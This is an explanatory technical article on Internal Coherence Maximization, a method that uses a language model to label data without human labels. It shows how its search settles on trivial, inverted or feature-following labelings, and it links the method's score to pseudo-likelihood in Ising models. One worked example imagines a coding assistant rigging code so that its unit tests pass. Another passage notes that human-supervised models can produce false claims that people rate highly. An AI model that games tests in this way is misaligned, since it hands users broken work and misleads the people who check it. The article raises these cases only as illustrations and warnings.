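# When a language model labels data by predicting its own labels: how the method settles on trivial or wrong answers

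## How a language model labels data by predicting its own labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) is an algorithm that uses a language model to label a dataset without any labels from people. It searches for a labeling, which assigns a label such as True or False to every item, in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM and found that on several benchmarks its labels were about as good for training as the correct ones. This is surprising because correct labels are not the only ones that predict each other well. If every item is labeled True, each label is trivial to predict from the rest. Labels are also easy to predict if they follow a conspicuous but irrelevant feature of the items, such as their tone. The search can settle on any of these labelings, and a user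 cannot tell which one it found from how well the labels predict each other.

### Base models and prediction from examples

A language model is first pre-trained to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call a model that has only been pre-trained a base model. They point out that good prediction requires knowledge. For example, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly.

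A base model can also learn a new task from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a simple example. The prompt lists a dozen sentences, each followed by an arrow and an invented label, with "foo" for sentences about pleasant things and "bar" for complaints. It ends with a new complaint and an arrow, and the model continues with "bar". Pre-training never linked these labels to those meanings, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change, so the rule can only have come from the prompt.

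Gao and Gao traced how this happens in three base models of three to four billion parameters. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. At the new sentence, other heads compare its class with the stored ones and copy out the labels that match. When Gao and Gao replaced one sentence in a six-example prompt with a sentence of the other class but kept the original label, the odds shifted toward the wrong label by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect. So the labels in a prompt strongly affect the next label through the concept they seem to express.

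The model outputs a probability for every possible next word. ICM needs only two of these, the probabilities of True and False given the examples so far.

### Why anyone wants labels without people

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by having people write good answers for it to imitate, or compare two answers and pick the better one. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), models trained this way can copy the mistakes a human would make or produce false claims that humans would rate highly. Both problems may get worse as models take on more complex work.

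Even experts' answers can be unreliable. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from physicists. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. Several of its correct answers seemed wrong at first, until the physicists rechecked their own reference solutions and found subtle errors. A model trained on the original solutions would have learned those errors. These problems had definite answers that the experts could recheck, which isn't possible for many tasks.

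Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to get a model to use what it knows on a task without any labels for that task. It assumes that the model already has this knowledge. Wen and colleagues argue that base models have learned a lot about concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, and that later training therefore only has to bring out this knowledge.

### Scoring a labeling

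ICM treats every task as a question about claims. An item might consist of a math problem, a proposed solution, and the words "I think this Claim is", after which the model supplies True or False. Write $x_i$ for the text of item $i$, $y_i$ for its label, $D$ for the set of labeled items, and $P_\theta$ for the probabilities that the base model gives. Mutual predictability is then

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)$$

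For each item, the method puts all the other items and their labels into the prompt and records the log probability of the item's current label. The formula adds up these log probabilities and doesn't include the correct answers. Each log probability is at most zero, so the best possible total is zero, which would mean that the model predicts every label with certainty.

The second part of the score concerns logical consistency, a set of simple rules that a labeling must obey. For math problems, two different answers to the same problem cannot both be True. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. The number of violations is

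$$\mathcal{I}(D)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}$$

where $i$ and $j$ each run over all the items, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels of items $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 if they do not. The full score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\cdot\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

Wen and colleagues start with the weight $\alpha$ at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels. They added the rules because mutual predictability alone can be high when every example has the same label. Without the rules, the search almost always ended with such a labeling on one of their datasets.

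Their worked example has four items, about honesty and unit tests (the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code). The labeling False, True, False, True gets a high score and beats a labeling in which items 2 and 4 are False. A made-up case with the same structure shows how such a result can arise. A coding assistant gives two replies, one that rigs the code to pass its unit tests and one that admits the tests still fail. Item 1 is the claim that the first reply is more honest, and item 2 is the claim that the second is. Items 3 and 4 are the same two claims about another programming job.

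Four items with two possible labels allow 16 labelings. If exactly one claim in each pair must be True, four remain. Two of these are mixed, favoring the admission in one job and the rigged code in the other. No single idea of honesty fits either mixed labeling, so its labels are hard to predict from one another. If the model gives each of those labels a probability of 0.5, the labeling's mutual predictability is 4 × ln 0.5, or about −2.8. The model might give each label in False, True, False, True a probability of 0.9, for a total of about −0.4.

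That leaves the mirror image, True, False, True, False, which breaks no rule and also fits a single idea, that rigging the tests is honest. But unlike foo and bar, True and False have meanings the model learned in pre-training. Gao and Gao found that when labels are the ordinary words for a concept, part of the model's prediction follows the examples in the prompt and part follows what the words mean. In the mirror image these two parts conflict, which lowers the probabilities. So the right answer scores higher here because of what the base model already associates with honesty, not because of anything in the formula.

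### How the search works

A dataset of 2,000 items has 2 to the power of 2,000 possible labelings, which is too many to score. ICM instead builds a labeling piece by piece, using a method modeled on simulated annealing. This search technique sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck early.

The search starts by giving random labels to a few items, typically eight. Without any examples, the model has too little context to identify the task and performs close to chance. Too many random labels are hard to correct, though Wen and colleagues found that even eight entirely wrong labels reduced performance only moderately.

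The algorithm then picks either a new item or one that already has a label, so that earlier mistakes can be corrected. New items that are logically related to a labeled one, such as another answer to the same math problem, are up to 100 times as likely to be picked. The algorithm prompts the model with the current labeled set and gives the item whichever label the model assigns the higher probability.

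The algorithm then tries to repair contradictions. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm lists every consistent way to label the two items, computes $U$ for each, and adopts the best if it improves the score. It repeats this for other contradictions, up to a fixed number of rounds. The penalty for contradictions in $U$ would have little effect by itself. The double sum counts each contradiction twice, so each one lowers $U$ by only 2 points. With $\alpha$ at 50, $U$ drops by the same amount when a single label's probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.86. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing $U$ without repairs left many contradictions. Because the algorithm makes repairs before deciding whether to accept the new label, it can keep a correct new label and change several wrong old ones, instead of rejecting the new label for contradicting them.

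Finally the algorithm compares $U$ before and after. If the score has gone up, the change stays. If it has gone down by some amount $d$, the change still stays with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on:

$$T=\max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1+0.99\log n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the current step number. With natural logarithms, the temperature is 10 at the first step, about 1.8 at step 100 and about 1.3 at step 1,000. A change that lowers $U$ by 2 points is therefore kept 82% of the time at the first step, 33% at step 100 and 21% at step 1,000.

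Under this rule, the search tends to add items the model is confident about before the rest. Log probabilities are negative, so adding an item lowers $U$ unless the new example makes the old ones easier to predict. If nothing else changes, an item whose label has probability 0.99 lowers $U$ by about 0.5, and one whose label has probability 0.7 lowers it by about 18. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues suggested in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that ICM benefits from this order, because easy items with accurate labels then serve as examples for hard ones. The model's early confident labels also influence all the later ones, whether or not the early labels are right.

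### A version for larger datasets

The basic algorithm requires all the labeled items to fit into one prompt, which is impossible when a single item runs to thousands of words. It is also slow. Wen and colleagues report that it needs only two to four steps per item, but as Shrivastava and colleagues note, each step runs the model once for every item labeled so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model took them hours on four high-end processors.

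For larger jobs, Wen and colleagues replace the long prompt with fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small dataset. The base model first labels every item without examples. Within each group of logically related items, the algorithm keeps the label with the highest probability and changes the others to agree with it. It then splits the data at random into several parts, called folds, keeping related items together. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of all the other folds, uses that copy to relabel the fold, and repairs contradictions as before. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and starts another round with a fresh split.

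Each label still comes from a model trained on other labels, but only those outside the item's fold, so the fold version trains one model per fold instead of one per item. Unlike the original, it never computes $U$, has no temperature, and cannot reject a relabeling that makes things worse. It replaces each label with the current prediction and repeats.

### What the method achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three standard benchmarks, which they recast as True-or-False questions. GSM8K has school math problems with proposed solutions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Alpaca has pairs of replies to a user, and the task is to judge which is more helpful and harmless. ICM labeled between 2,048 and 2,560 training items per benchmark. The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on those labels and measured its accuracy on separate test items. For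 comparison, they trained the same model on the benchmark's own correct labels, called golden labels, or, for Alpaca, on human annotators' labels. They also tried labels from GPT-4o, a commercial assistant. A fourth task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% |
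| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% |

Without any examples or training, the base models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so the gains are large. On Alpaca, though, the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore beat noisy individual judgments at predicting a majority vote. The TruthfulQA score is probably too high. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that dataset used the golden labels, because it required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their golden labels agreed. One plainly false answer could then settle the labels of harder ones. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with the published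 code, and found that simpler methods did nearly as well on these benchmarks.

Author gender is the only one of the four tasks where the base model is clearly better than people. Five annotators, all experienced readers and writers, scored about 60% on a sample of the test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM. This task comes closest to the intended use, where human labels would limit the model. It is still a narrow case, because the authors stated their own gender, so there is a correct answer to check against.

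The method also works on questions of opinion. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how a given group, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one US party, would answer survey questions. They then gave a model the inferred answers as examples in a prompt and had it predict the group's answers to other questions. On international surveys, accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with golden labels. On American surveys, it was 81.9% with ICM's labels and 81.0% with golden labels. Results were similarly close on two further datasets, one of preferred styles of reply and one of open-ended political answers. The method can fail when the base model is weak. With OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model tested, performance on three of the four datasets was worse with ICM's examples than with no examples.

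In the most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant without human labels. They used the fold version, with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, on these labels, and then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to get high scores from it. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with production-grade human labels. Another reward model, from Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on math and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a different assistant, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

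On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels beat the one trained on ICM labels on average. Much of the difference came from two difficult sets, one of tricky chat comparisons and one of math, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and the one trained on human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to ICM drawing only on abilities the base model already has, whereas good human labels can teach it something new.

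## What counts as a degenerate fixed point

ICM, its fold version and most of the simpler methods tested since repeat one operation, giving an item the label to which the model assigns the highest probability after seeing other labeled items. In the plain form, which Shrivastava and colleagues call bootstrapping, the model's predictions from one round serve as the examples in the next round's prompts. All of these methods can stop at labelings that the operation doesn't change.

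### Fixed points

For an item $x_i$ with current label $y_i$, the relabeling step is

$$y_i \leftarrow \arg\max_{y}\ P_\theta\big(y \mid x_i,\ D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)$$

A fixed point is a labeling in which no label changes when the model predicts it from all the others. With two possible labels, this means the model gives every current label a probability of at least 0.5. The definition doesn't use the golden labels, so a fixed point can be entirely right or entirely wrong.

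If the model's probabilities all come from one joint distribution over labelings, relabeling items one at a time never lowers the joint probability, so the process eventually stops. Relabeling all the items at once may instead cycle forever. For example, suppose two items start as True and False, and each most likely has the same label as the other. Both labels flip at every step, so the items become False and True, then True and False again.

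Once ICM, the algorithm in Wen and colleagues, has labeled every item, it cannot leave a fixed point that breaks no consistency rule. It can accept a change that lowers its score, but it only proposes the most likely label, which at a fixed point is the label the item already has.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study a version of the method that can leave a fixed point because it draws each new label at random and so sometimes picks a less likely one. They show that if every labeling is reachable, then in the long run this version spends the most time on labelings with high joint probability. They also warn that this may take very long if the draws strongly favor the most likely label.

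### Local and global maxima

A labeling is a local maximum of a score if no change to a single label raises the score. It is a global maximum if no other labeling scores higher.

Fixed points are the same as local maxima of the joint probability, but not of mutual predictability, because changing one label also changes the prompt for every other item. Suppose a model labels two items and gives a joint probability of 0.40 to True, True; 0.35 to True, False; 0.25 to False, True; and zero to False, False. The only fixed point is True, True, where the labels have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.53 given each other, for a mutual predictability of −1.11. But True, False scores higher, at −0.76. Its second label has a probability of only 0.47, but its first label is certain, because the two items are never both False. So the labeling with the highest mutual predictability isn't a fixed point. Relabeling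 its second item as True would lower the score, so ICM would usually reject the change.

### A bad objective or a bad search

A search can end at a wrong labeling for two reasons. In an objective failure, the wrong labeling scores higher than the true one, so even a perfect search would choose it. In a search failure, the true labeling scores highest but the search doesn't find it.

Researchers in machine translation make the same distinction. A translation model gives every possible translation a probability, and a separate search looks for the most probable one. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, calls it a search error when the search misses the most probable translation, and a model error when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. The usual search keeps only a few partial translations at a time, so it can miss the most probable translation.

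Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this with an exact search, which always finds the translation the model scores highest. On a standard English-German test set, the usual search had missed that translation for most sentences, even when it kept 100 candidates. But for more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty. The search errors had hidden a much worse model error, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems needed just the right amount of search error to work.

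How often degenerate answers arise depends on the task. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that inflect single words, for example turning "walk" into "walked". The most probable output was almost never empty, and even a simple search often found it. Without consistency rules, ICM almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

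A search can miss the best answer even in a very small problem. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a person chooses one sauce for burgers and one for fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, each of four combinations without mayonnaise has 0.175, and mayonnaise on only one has zero. A search that starts from mustard and ketchup and changes one sauce at a time never reaches mayonnaise on both, the most probable combination. Something similar probably happened when Wen and colleagues started ICM with a label on every item, either random or predicted without examples. The search often got stuck in a poor labeling, though it found good labels with the same score when it started with only eight labeled items.

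The two failures need different remedies. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result. This helps when a single search would miss the highest-scoring labeling, but if that labeling is wrong, more attempts make the search more likely to find it.

Golden labels make it easy to tell which failure occurred: if they score higher than the labels the search found, the search failed. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM on 256 Alpaca items, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the run had labeled every item. The search may have been moving toward a wrong labeling with a higher score, or the search itself may have failed.

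### Kinds of degenerate labeling

A degenerate labeling is a fixed point that scores well but doesn't express the concept the user asked for.

The simplest degenerate fixed point is a constant labeling, which gives every item the same label. If most items truly have that label, it is a majority-class labeling, and its accuracy can be high. One test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used sequences of computer commands, and 99% of the training examples were safe. Labeling them all safe would be 99% accurate but miss every attack. In another version, every training example was safe, so the constant labeling was correct.

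A labeling can also be coherent for the wrong concept if it consistently follows some other salient feature of the items. The same paper describes math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and extra punctuation added to one of the two at random. A labeling that calls the heavily punctuated solution correct would be very easy to predict but right only about half the time.

Finally, every label can be inverted. The labeling then separates true claims from false ones perfectly but swaps their names, so its accuracy is 0%. This was a known problem with Contrast-Consistent Search, an earlier unsupervised method. It searches inside the model for a direction along which a claim and its negation get confident and opposite answers, but it doesn't determine which end of that direction means True. When Wen and colleagues compared it with ICM, they scored both possibilities and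 reported the better one, which a user without golden labels couldn't do. ICM is partly protected from inversion because the model has already learned what the words True and False mean.

### A toy model with four fixed points

A small example with made-up numbers shows how all these labelings can be fixed points at once, even if the predictor starts out almost certain that the labels express truth.

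There are 20 items, and the correct label is True for 10 of them. Five of the true items and five of the false items contain an exclamation mark. The predictor models the labels as coming from one of four rules, with each label following the rule with a fixed probability.

| Rule | Prior probability | Chance that a label follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label by truth | about 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Label True if there is an exclamation mark | 0.01 | 0.95 |
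| Always label True | 0.000001 | 0.99 |
| Label by inverted truth | 0.000001 | 0.80 |

Truth is followed less reliably than the exclamation mark because it is harder to judge.

To predict one label, the predictor looks at the other 19 and updates its belief in each rule by Bayes' theorem. If rule $r$ has prior probability $\pi_r$ and reliability $p_r$, and $a_r$ of the 19 labels follow it, its new weight is

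$$w_r \propto \pi_r\, p_r^{\,a_r}(1-p_r)^{19-a_r}$$

The predictor then averages the four rules' predictions using these weights. Qiu and colleagues use the same kind of predictor as one of their basic examples.

In the inverted labeling, whichever item is being predicted, the other 19 labels all follow the inverted rule and contradict the truth rule. Each is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely under the inverted rule, so together they favor it by a factor of 4 to the power of 19, or about 275 billion. The prior favored the truth rule by a factor of only 990,000, so the odds are now about 280,000 to 1 for the inverted rule. The predictor therefore gives the item's current label, which is wrong, a probability of 0.80. The same holds for every item, so the inverted labeling is a fixed point.

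The exclamation-mark labeling works the same way. Given the prior and the other labels, the exclamation-mark rule is at least 69,000 times as probable as the truth rule, and each label gets a probability of 0.95.

The all-True labeling is less clear-cut because half of its labels agree with the truth. For a truly False item, the final odds for "always True" over truth are about 15 to 1, and the label True has a probability of 0.94. For a truly True item, the odds are about 61 to 1 and the probability is 0.99.

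Adding up the natural logarithms of the 20 probabilities gives the mutual predictability of each labeling.

| Labeling | Accuracy | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 0.80 | 20 × ln 0.80 ≈ −4.5 |
| Inverted truth | 0% | 0.80 | 20 × ln 0.80 ≈ −4.5 |
| Exclamation mark | 50% | 0.95 | 20 × ln 0.95 ≈ −1.0 |
| All True | 50% | 0.99 or 0.94 | about −0.7 |

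All four labelings are fixed points, since every probability is above 0.5. The rule behind the correct labeling had nearly all of the prior probability, but that labeling ties for the lowest score of the four. The all-True labeling, whose rule had a prior probability of one in a million, has the highest score of all 1,048,576 possible labelings. The fault is in the objective, and a better search would make the result worse. A search that started near the correct labeling could stay there, so the result depends heavily on the starting labels.

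The prior has so little effect because the model predicts each label from the 19 others, which are enough to identify the rule. The score then depends only on how confidently the model can predict labels from that rule. If the truth rule had a reliability of 0.99 instead of 0.80, the true labeling would score −0.2, ahead of the exclamation-mark labeling and level with the all-True labeling. So mutual predictability works best when the model is already confident about the concept. The joint probability, which includes the full prior, is highest for the true labeling even with the original numbers.

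With fewer items, the prior can still rule out the wrong labelings. With four items, one for each combination of truth and exclamation mark, the true labeling is the only one of the four labelings that is a fixed point. With eight items in the same proportions, the exclamation-mark labeling also becomes a fixed point, followed by the inverted labeling at 12 items and the all-True labeling at 20. So the four-item honesty example in the previous section can be misleading, because a model's prior knowledge may rule out the inverted labeling for four items but not for thousands.

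### Adding a consistency rule

Now suppose the 20 items form 10 pairs of contradictory claims, and exactly one claim in each pair must be True. The all-True labeling breaks this rule in every pair, so it is no longer allowed.

The exclamation-mark labeling may remain. Suppose one claim in each pair has an exclamation mark, and the marked claim is true in five pairs and false in the other five. The labeling then marks one claim in each pair as True, so it satisfies the rule and has the highest score of the labelings that remain. The inverted labeling also satisfies the rule, because swapping both labels in a pair still leaves one True and one False. The rule would remove the exclamation-mark labeling only if some pair had the mark on both claims or on neither.

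The exact wording of the rule matters too. ICM's rule for math problems only forbids labeling two different answers to a problem True, so labeling every answer False satisfies it. When Shrivastava and colleagues enforced consistency in their own methods, they likewise labeled all the solutions to a problem False if the model rated none as likely to be correct.

### Random errors and missing concepts

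Not every bad labeling is degenerate. Suppose we flip 4 of the 20 labels in the true labeling, one for each combination of truth and exclamation mark. The other labels still clearly follow the truth rule, so each wrong label has a probability of only 0.2. The labeling is 80% accurate but scores −10.0, far below the exclamation-mark labeling. It isn't a fixed point, because relabeling any of the four wrong items corrects its label.

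Scattered errors also affect real models differently from errors that fit together. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with randomly perturbed labels of the same accuracy, and the model did substantially better with ICM's labels as examples. Mahbub and colleagues ran a similar test on survey questions, changing ICM's labels at random while keeping their accuracy within half a percentage point. Predictions for new questions became about eight points less accurate on both sets of surveys, and on the international set, the perturbed examples were no better than no examples. These results are encouraging for ICM when its labels mostly express the right concept, but they also suggest that labels that consistently follow a wrong concept could teach that concept very effectively.

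A different problem arises when the model lacks the concept and can't tell true items from false ones even with correct examples in the prompt. Each golden label then gets a probability of about 0.5, so twenty of them score about −13.9, and nothing keeps the search at the right answer.

Sometimes the model could apply the intended concept but has no indication of what that concept is. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". The golden labels always preferred that poem, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM matched the golden labels no better than chance. Its labels may still have been a reasonable ranking of the poems by quality, as the prompt requested, so the result doesn't show that they were degenerate.

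### What the toy model leaves out

The toy predictor follows Bayes' theorem exactly, so the order of the labeled items doesn't affect its predictions, but in a real prompt the order can matter. Qiu and colleagues treat in-context learning as roughly Bayesian, but say that nobody has yet bounded the error.

The toy predictor also has the task built in, whereas a base model has to infer it from the examples. Even badly labeled examples help a base model. Shrivastava and colleagues found that prompts with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many examples with golden labels. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples must help in other ways, such as by showing the format and subject of the task.

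In a real model, the other labels may not override prior knowledge so completely, which would make an inverted labeling harder to sustain than in the toy model. A real model can also combine rules in ways the toy model can't, such as labeling easy items on their merits and hard ones by their tone.

The numbers in the toy example are arbitrary, so it can't show how often labels follow a salient feature instead of the intended one in practice, but this does happen. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested bootstrapping and other methods on political statements, with a prompt to identify which were factually correct. Most methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than they matched the facts.

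## Pseudo-likelihood and why its consistency theorem does not cover chosen labels

Mutual predictability has the same form as pseudo-likelihood, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to fit models of variables that influence one another. Under fairly mild conditions, fitting a model this way recovers its true parameters as the amount of data grows. This guarantee is not a reason to trust labels with high mutual predictability, because it applies to fitting a model to real data, whereas ICM keeps the model fixed and chooses the labels that serve as data.

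### Avoiding the joint probability

The standard example is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It has $n$ variables called spins, each equal to +1 or −1, and connected spins tend to match. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between spins $i$ and $j$, the probability of a whole configuration $x$ is

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}x_ix_j+B\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

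The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the spins attract one another, and $B$ is an outside pull toward +1 (or toward −1 if it is negative). The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it directly requires summing the exponential over every possible configuration. There are 1,048,576 configurations for 20 spins, and each additional spin doubles that number. Xu and Mukherjee (2022), in *Inference in Ising Models on Dense Regular Graphs*, call this constant one of the major challenges in analyzing Ising models. Because $Z$ changes with $\beta$, it is also hard to find the $\beta$ that makes the observed data most probable.

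The statistician Julian Besag proposed a way around this in 1974. Instead of the probability of the whole configuration, his method uses the probability of each spin given all the others. This only requires comparing two configurations that differ in one spin, so $Z$ cancels out:

$$P(x_i=+1\mid \text{other spins})=\frac{e^{\beta m_i+B}}{e^{\beta m_i+B}+e^{-\beta m_i-B}},\qquad m_i=\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$$

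Here $m_i$ is the weighted sum of the spins connected to spin $i$. If most of them are +1, then $m_i$ is positive and spin $i$ leans toward +1 too. The pseudo-likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the spins:

$$PL(\beta,B)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{other spins})$$

The logarithm of the pseudo-likelihood is a sum of log probabilities, one for each spin given all the other spins. If we replace the spins with labels and let a language model supply the probabilities, this sum is mutual predictability. A statistician estimates $\beta$ and $B$ by finding the values that maximize the pseudo-likelihood. When only $\beta$ is unknown, trying values on a grid is enough.

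### What the theorems promise

An estimator is consistent if, as the data grow, the probability that its estimate falls within any given distance of the true value approaches 1. In most of the results below, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the data halves it.

Pseudo-likelihood works because real data contain exceptions. Suppose a spin with certain neighbors is +1 in 88% of cases. A model that predicts 88% gets an average log probability of −0.37 on such spins. A model that predicts 99% scores slightly better in most cases but much worse on the exceptions, so its average is −0.56. With enough data, the true probabilities get the best score.

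In *Near Universal Consistency of the Maximum Pseudolikelihood Estimator for Discrete Models*, Nguyen (2017) proved that the estimated conditional probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of independent samples grows. This holds for every model whose variables have finitely many possible values, as long as the conditional probabilities all fit a single joint distribution. However, more than one joint distribution may be compatible with the same conditional probabilities.

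A labeled dataset is more like a single sample, because any of its labels may depend on any other. Chatterjee (2007), in *Estimation in spin glasses*, showed that one sample can be enough to estimate $\beta$ when there is no outside pull. Besides a positive $\beta$, the proof needs two conditions. The first limits the spins' combined influence on each other as their number grows. The second is that the logarithm of $Z$ per spin, minus its value for independent spins, stays above zero, which ensures that the attraction has a detectable effect.

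Daskalakis, Dikkala and Panageas (2019), in *Regression from Dependent Observations*, studied a case closer to labeling, in which each label depends both on its own input and on the other labels. One of their examples is a survey of American students in grades 7 to 12, who each named up to 10 friends. A student's behavior may reflect the student's own background as well as what those friends do. In their model,

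$$P(y_i=+1\mid \text{other labels})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-2(\theta\cdot x_i+\beta\sum_{j\ne i} A_{ij}y_j)\big)}$$

where $x_i$ is now a list of numbers describing item $i$, and $\theta$ contains their weights. From one sample, pseudo-likelihood recovers both $\theta$ and $\beta$, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

This result also has conditions. The parameters and inputs must stay within fixed limits, and no input feature may be redundant. The connections must be known in advance, and the absolute strengths of each item's connections must add up to at most 1. The squares of all the entries $A_{ij}$ must also add up to at least a fixed multiple of $n$, so influence has to be concentrated on a limited number of neighbors. If every item influences every other equally, with strength $1/(n-1)$, the squares add up to only about 1 however large $n$ is. An ICM prompt may be closer to this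 excluded case, because it includes every labeled item except the one being predicted.

### Where one sample is not enough

The Curie-Weiss model is the version in which every spin attracts every other equally. When $\beta$ is below 1 and there is no outside pull, a large sample splits about evenly between +1 and −1, whatever $\beta$ is. Chatterjee showed that the pseudo-likelihood estimate of $\beta$ then approaches 1 regardless of the true value, even for independent coin flips, where $\beta$ is 0.

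No other method can solve this problem in densely connected networks. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2015) proved in *Inference in Ising Models* that no test can use a single sample from such a network, however large, to reliably distinguish two weak attractions. Estimation works in networks where every spin has the same number of neighbors, $d$, if $d$ stays small compared with $n$. But when $\beta$ is below 1, the error shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so networks with more neighbors per spin need a larger sample for the same accuracy.

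Estimation becomes harder when $\beta$ and $B$ are both unknown. *Joint estimation of parameters in Ising model* (Ghosal and Mukherjee, 2018) showed that no method can consistently recover both in the Curie-Weiss model or in dense random networks, even when the attraction is strong. A sample looks too much like independent spins with the same average, $t$, and many pairs of parameters produce that average, because they only need to satisfy $t=\tanh(\beta t+B)$. If 65% of the spins are +1, then $t$ is 0.3. An attraction of $\beta=1$ with an outside pull of $B\approx 0.01$ fits this, and so does $\beta=0.5$ with $B\approx 0.16$. Similarly, if 65% of the labels in a dataset are True, we may not be able to tell whether the labels follow each other or each leans toward True on its own.

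Pseudo-likelihood recovers one of the two parameters if the other is known, and it recovers both if each spin has a limited number of neighbors.

### Fixed data or fixed parameters

All these theorems treat the data as a fixed random draw from the true distribution and vary the parameters to find those that produced them. ICM, the search by Wen and colleagues, instead fixes the base model's parameters and varies the labels, keeping those that give a high score. The resulting labels are not a random draw from any distribution. Real data contain exceptions that penalize overconfidence, but the search tends to remove them because it replaces unlikely labels with likely ones.

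Suppose, for example, that twenty spins all attract each other equally, so that every $A_{ij}$ is 1/19, with $\beta$ equal to 1 and no outside pull. If all the spins are equal, each has a probability of about 0.88 given the others, and the log pseudo-likelihood is about −2.5. If ten are +1 and ten are −1, each spin matches nine others and differs from ten. Its probability is then about 0.47 and the total is about −14.9, slightly worse than if each spin had a probability of 0.5. A search that chooses the spins to maximize the log pseudo-likelihood will therefore make them all equal. All +1 and all −1 are also the only fixed points, because in any mixed configuration at least one spin disagrees with the majority of the others.

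The spins are rarely all equal in real samples from this model. Each all-equal configuration is about 37,000 times as probable as any particular even split, but there are 184,756 even splits and only two all-equal configurations. In total, the spins are all equal in about 2% of samples and evenly split in about 5%, and most samples fall somewhere in between. Yet the search always returns an all-equal configuration, even though the model's parameters are exactly right.

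Suppose a statistician tries to estimate $\beta$ from the all-equal configuration. The log pseudo-likelihood is −2.5 at $\beta = 1$, −0.36 at $\beta = 2$ and −0.001 at $\beta = 5$. It keeps rising toward zero as $\beta$ grows but never reaches it, so no finite value of $\beta$ maximizes it. Chatterjee defines the estimate as infinite in such cases, and Ghosal and Mukherjee list all-equal samples among those for which the estimate doesn't exist.

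Their list also includes every sample in which each spin has the same sign as the weighted sum of its neighbors. With no outside pull, these samples are exactly the fixed points of the relabeling step. The estimated strength is infinite for all of them, because a stronger attraction always makes each spin easier to predict. A consistent estimator is rarely infinite on large samples, so where Chatterjee's theorem holds, a large real sample is almost never a fixed point. The theorem therefore applies to data very unlike the labelings where ICM's search tends to stop.

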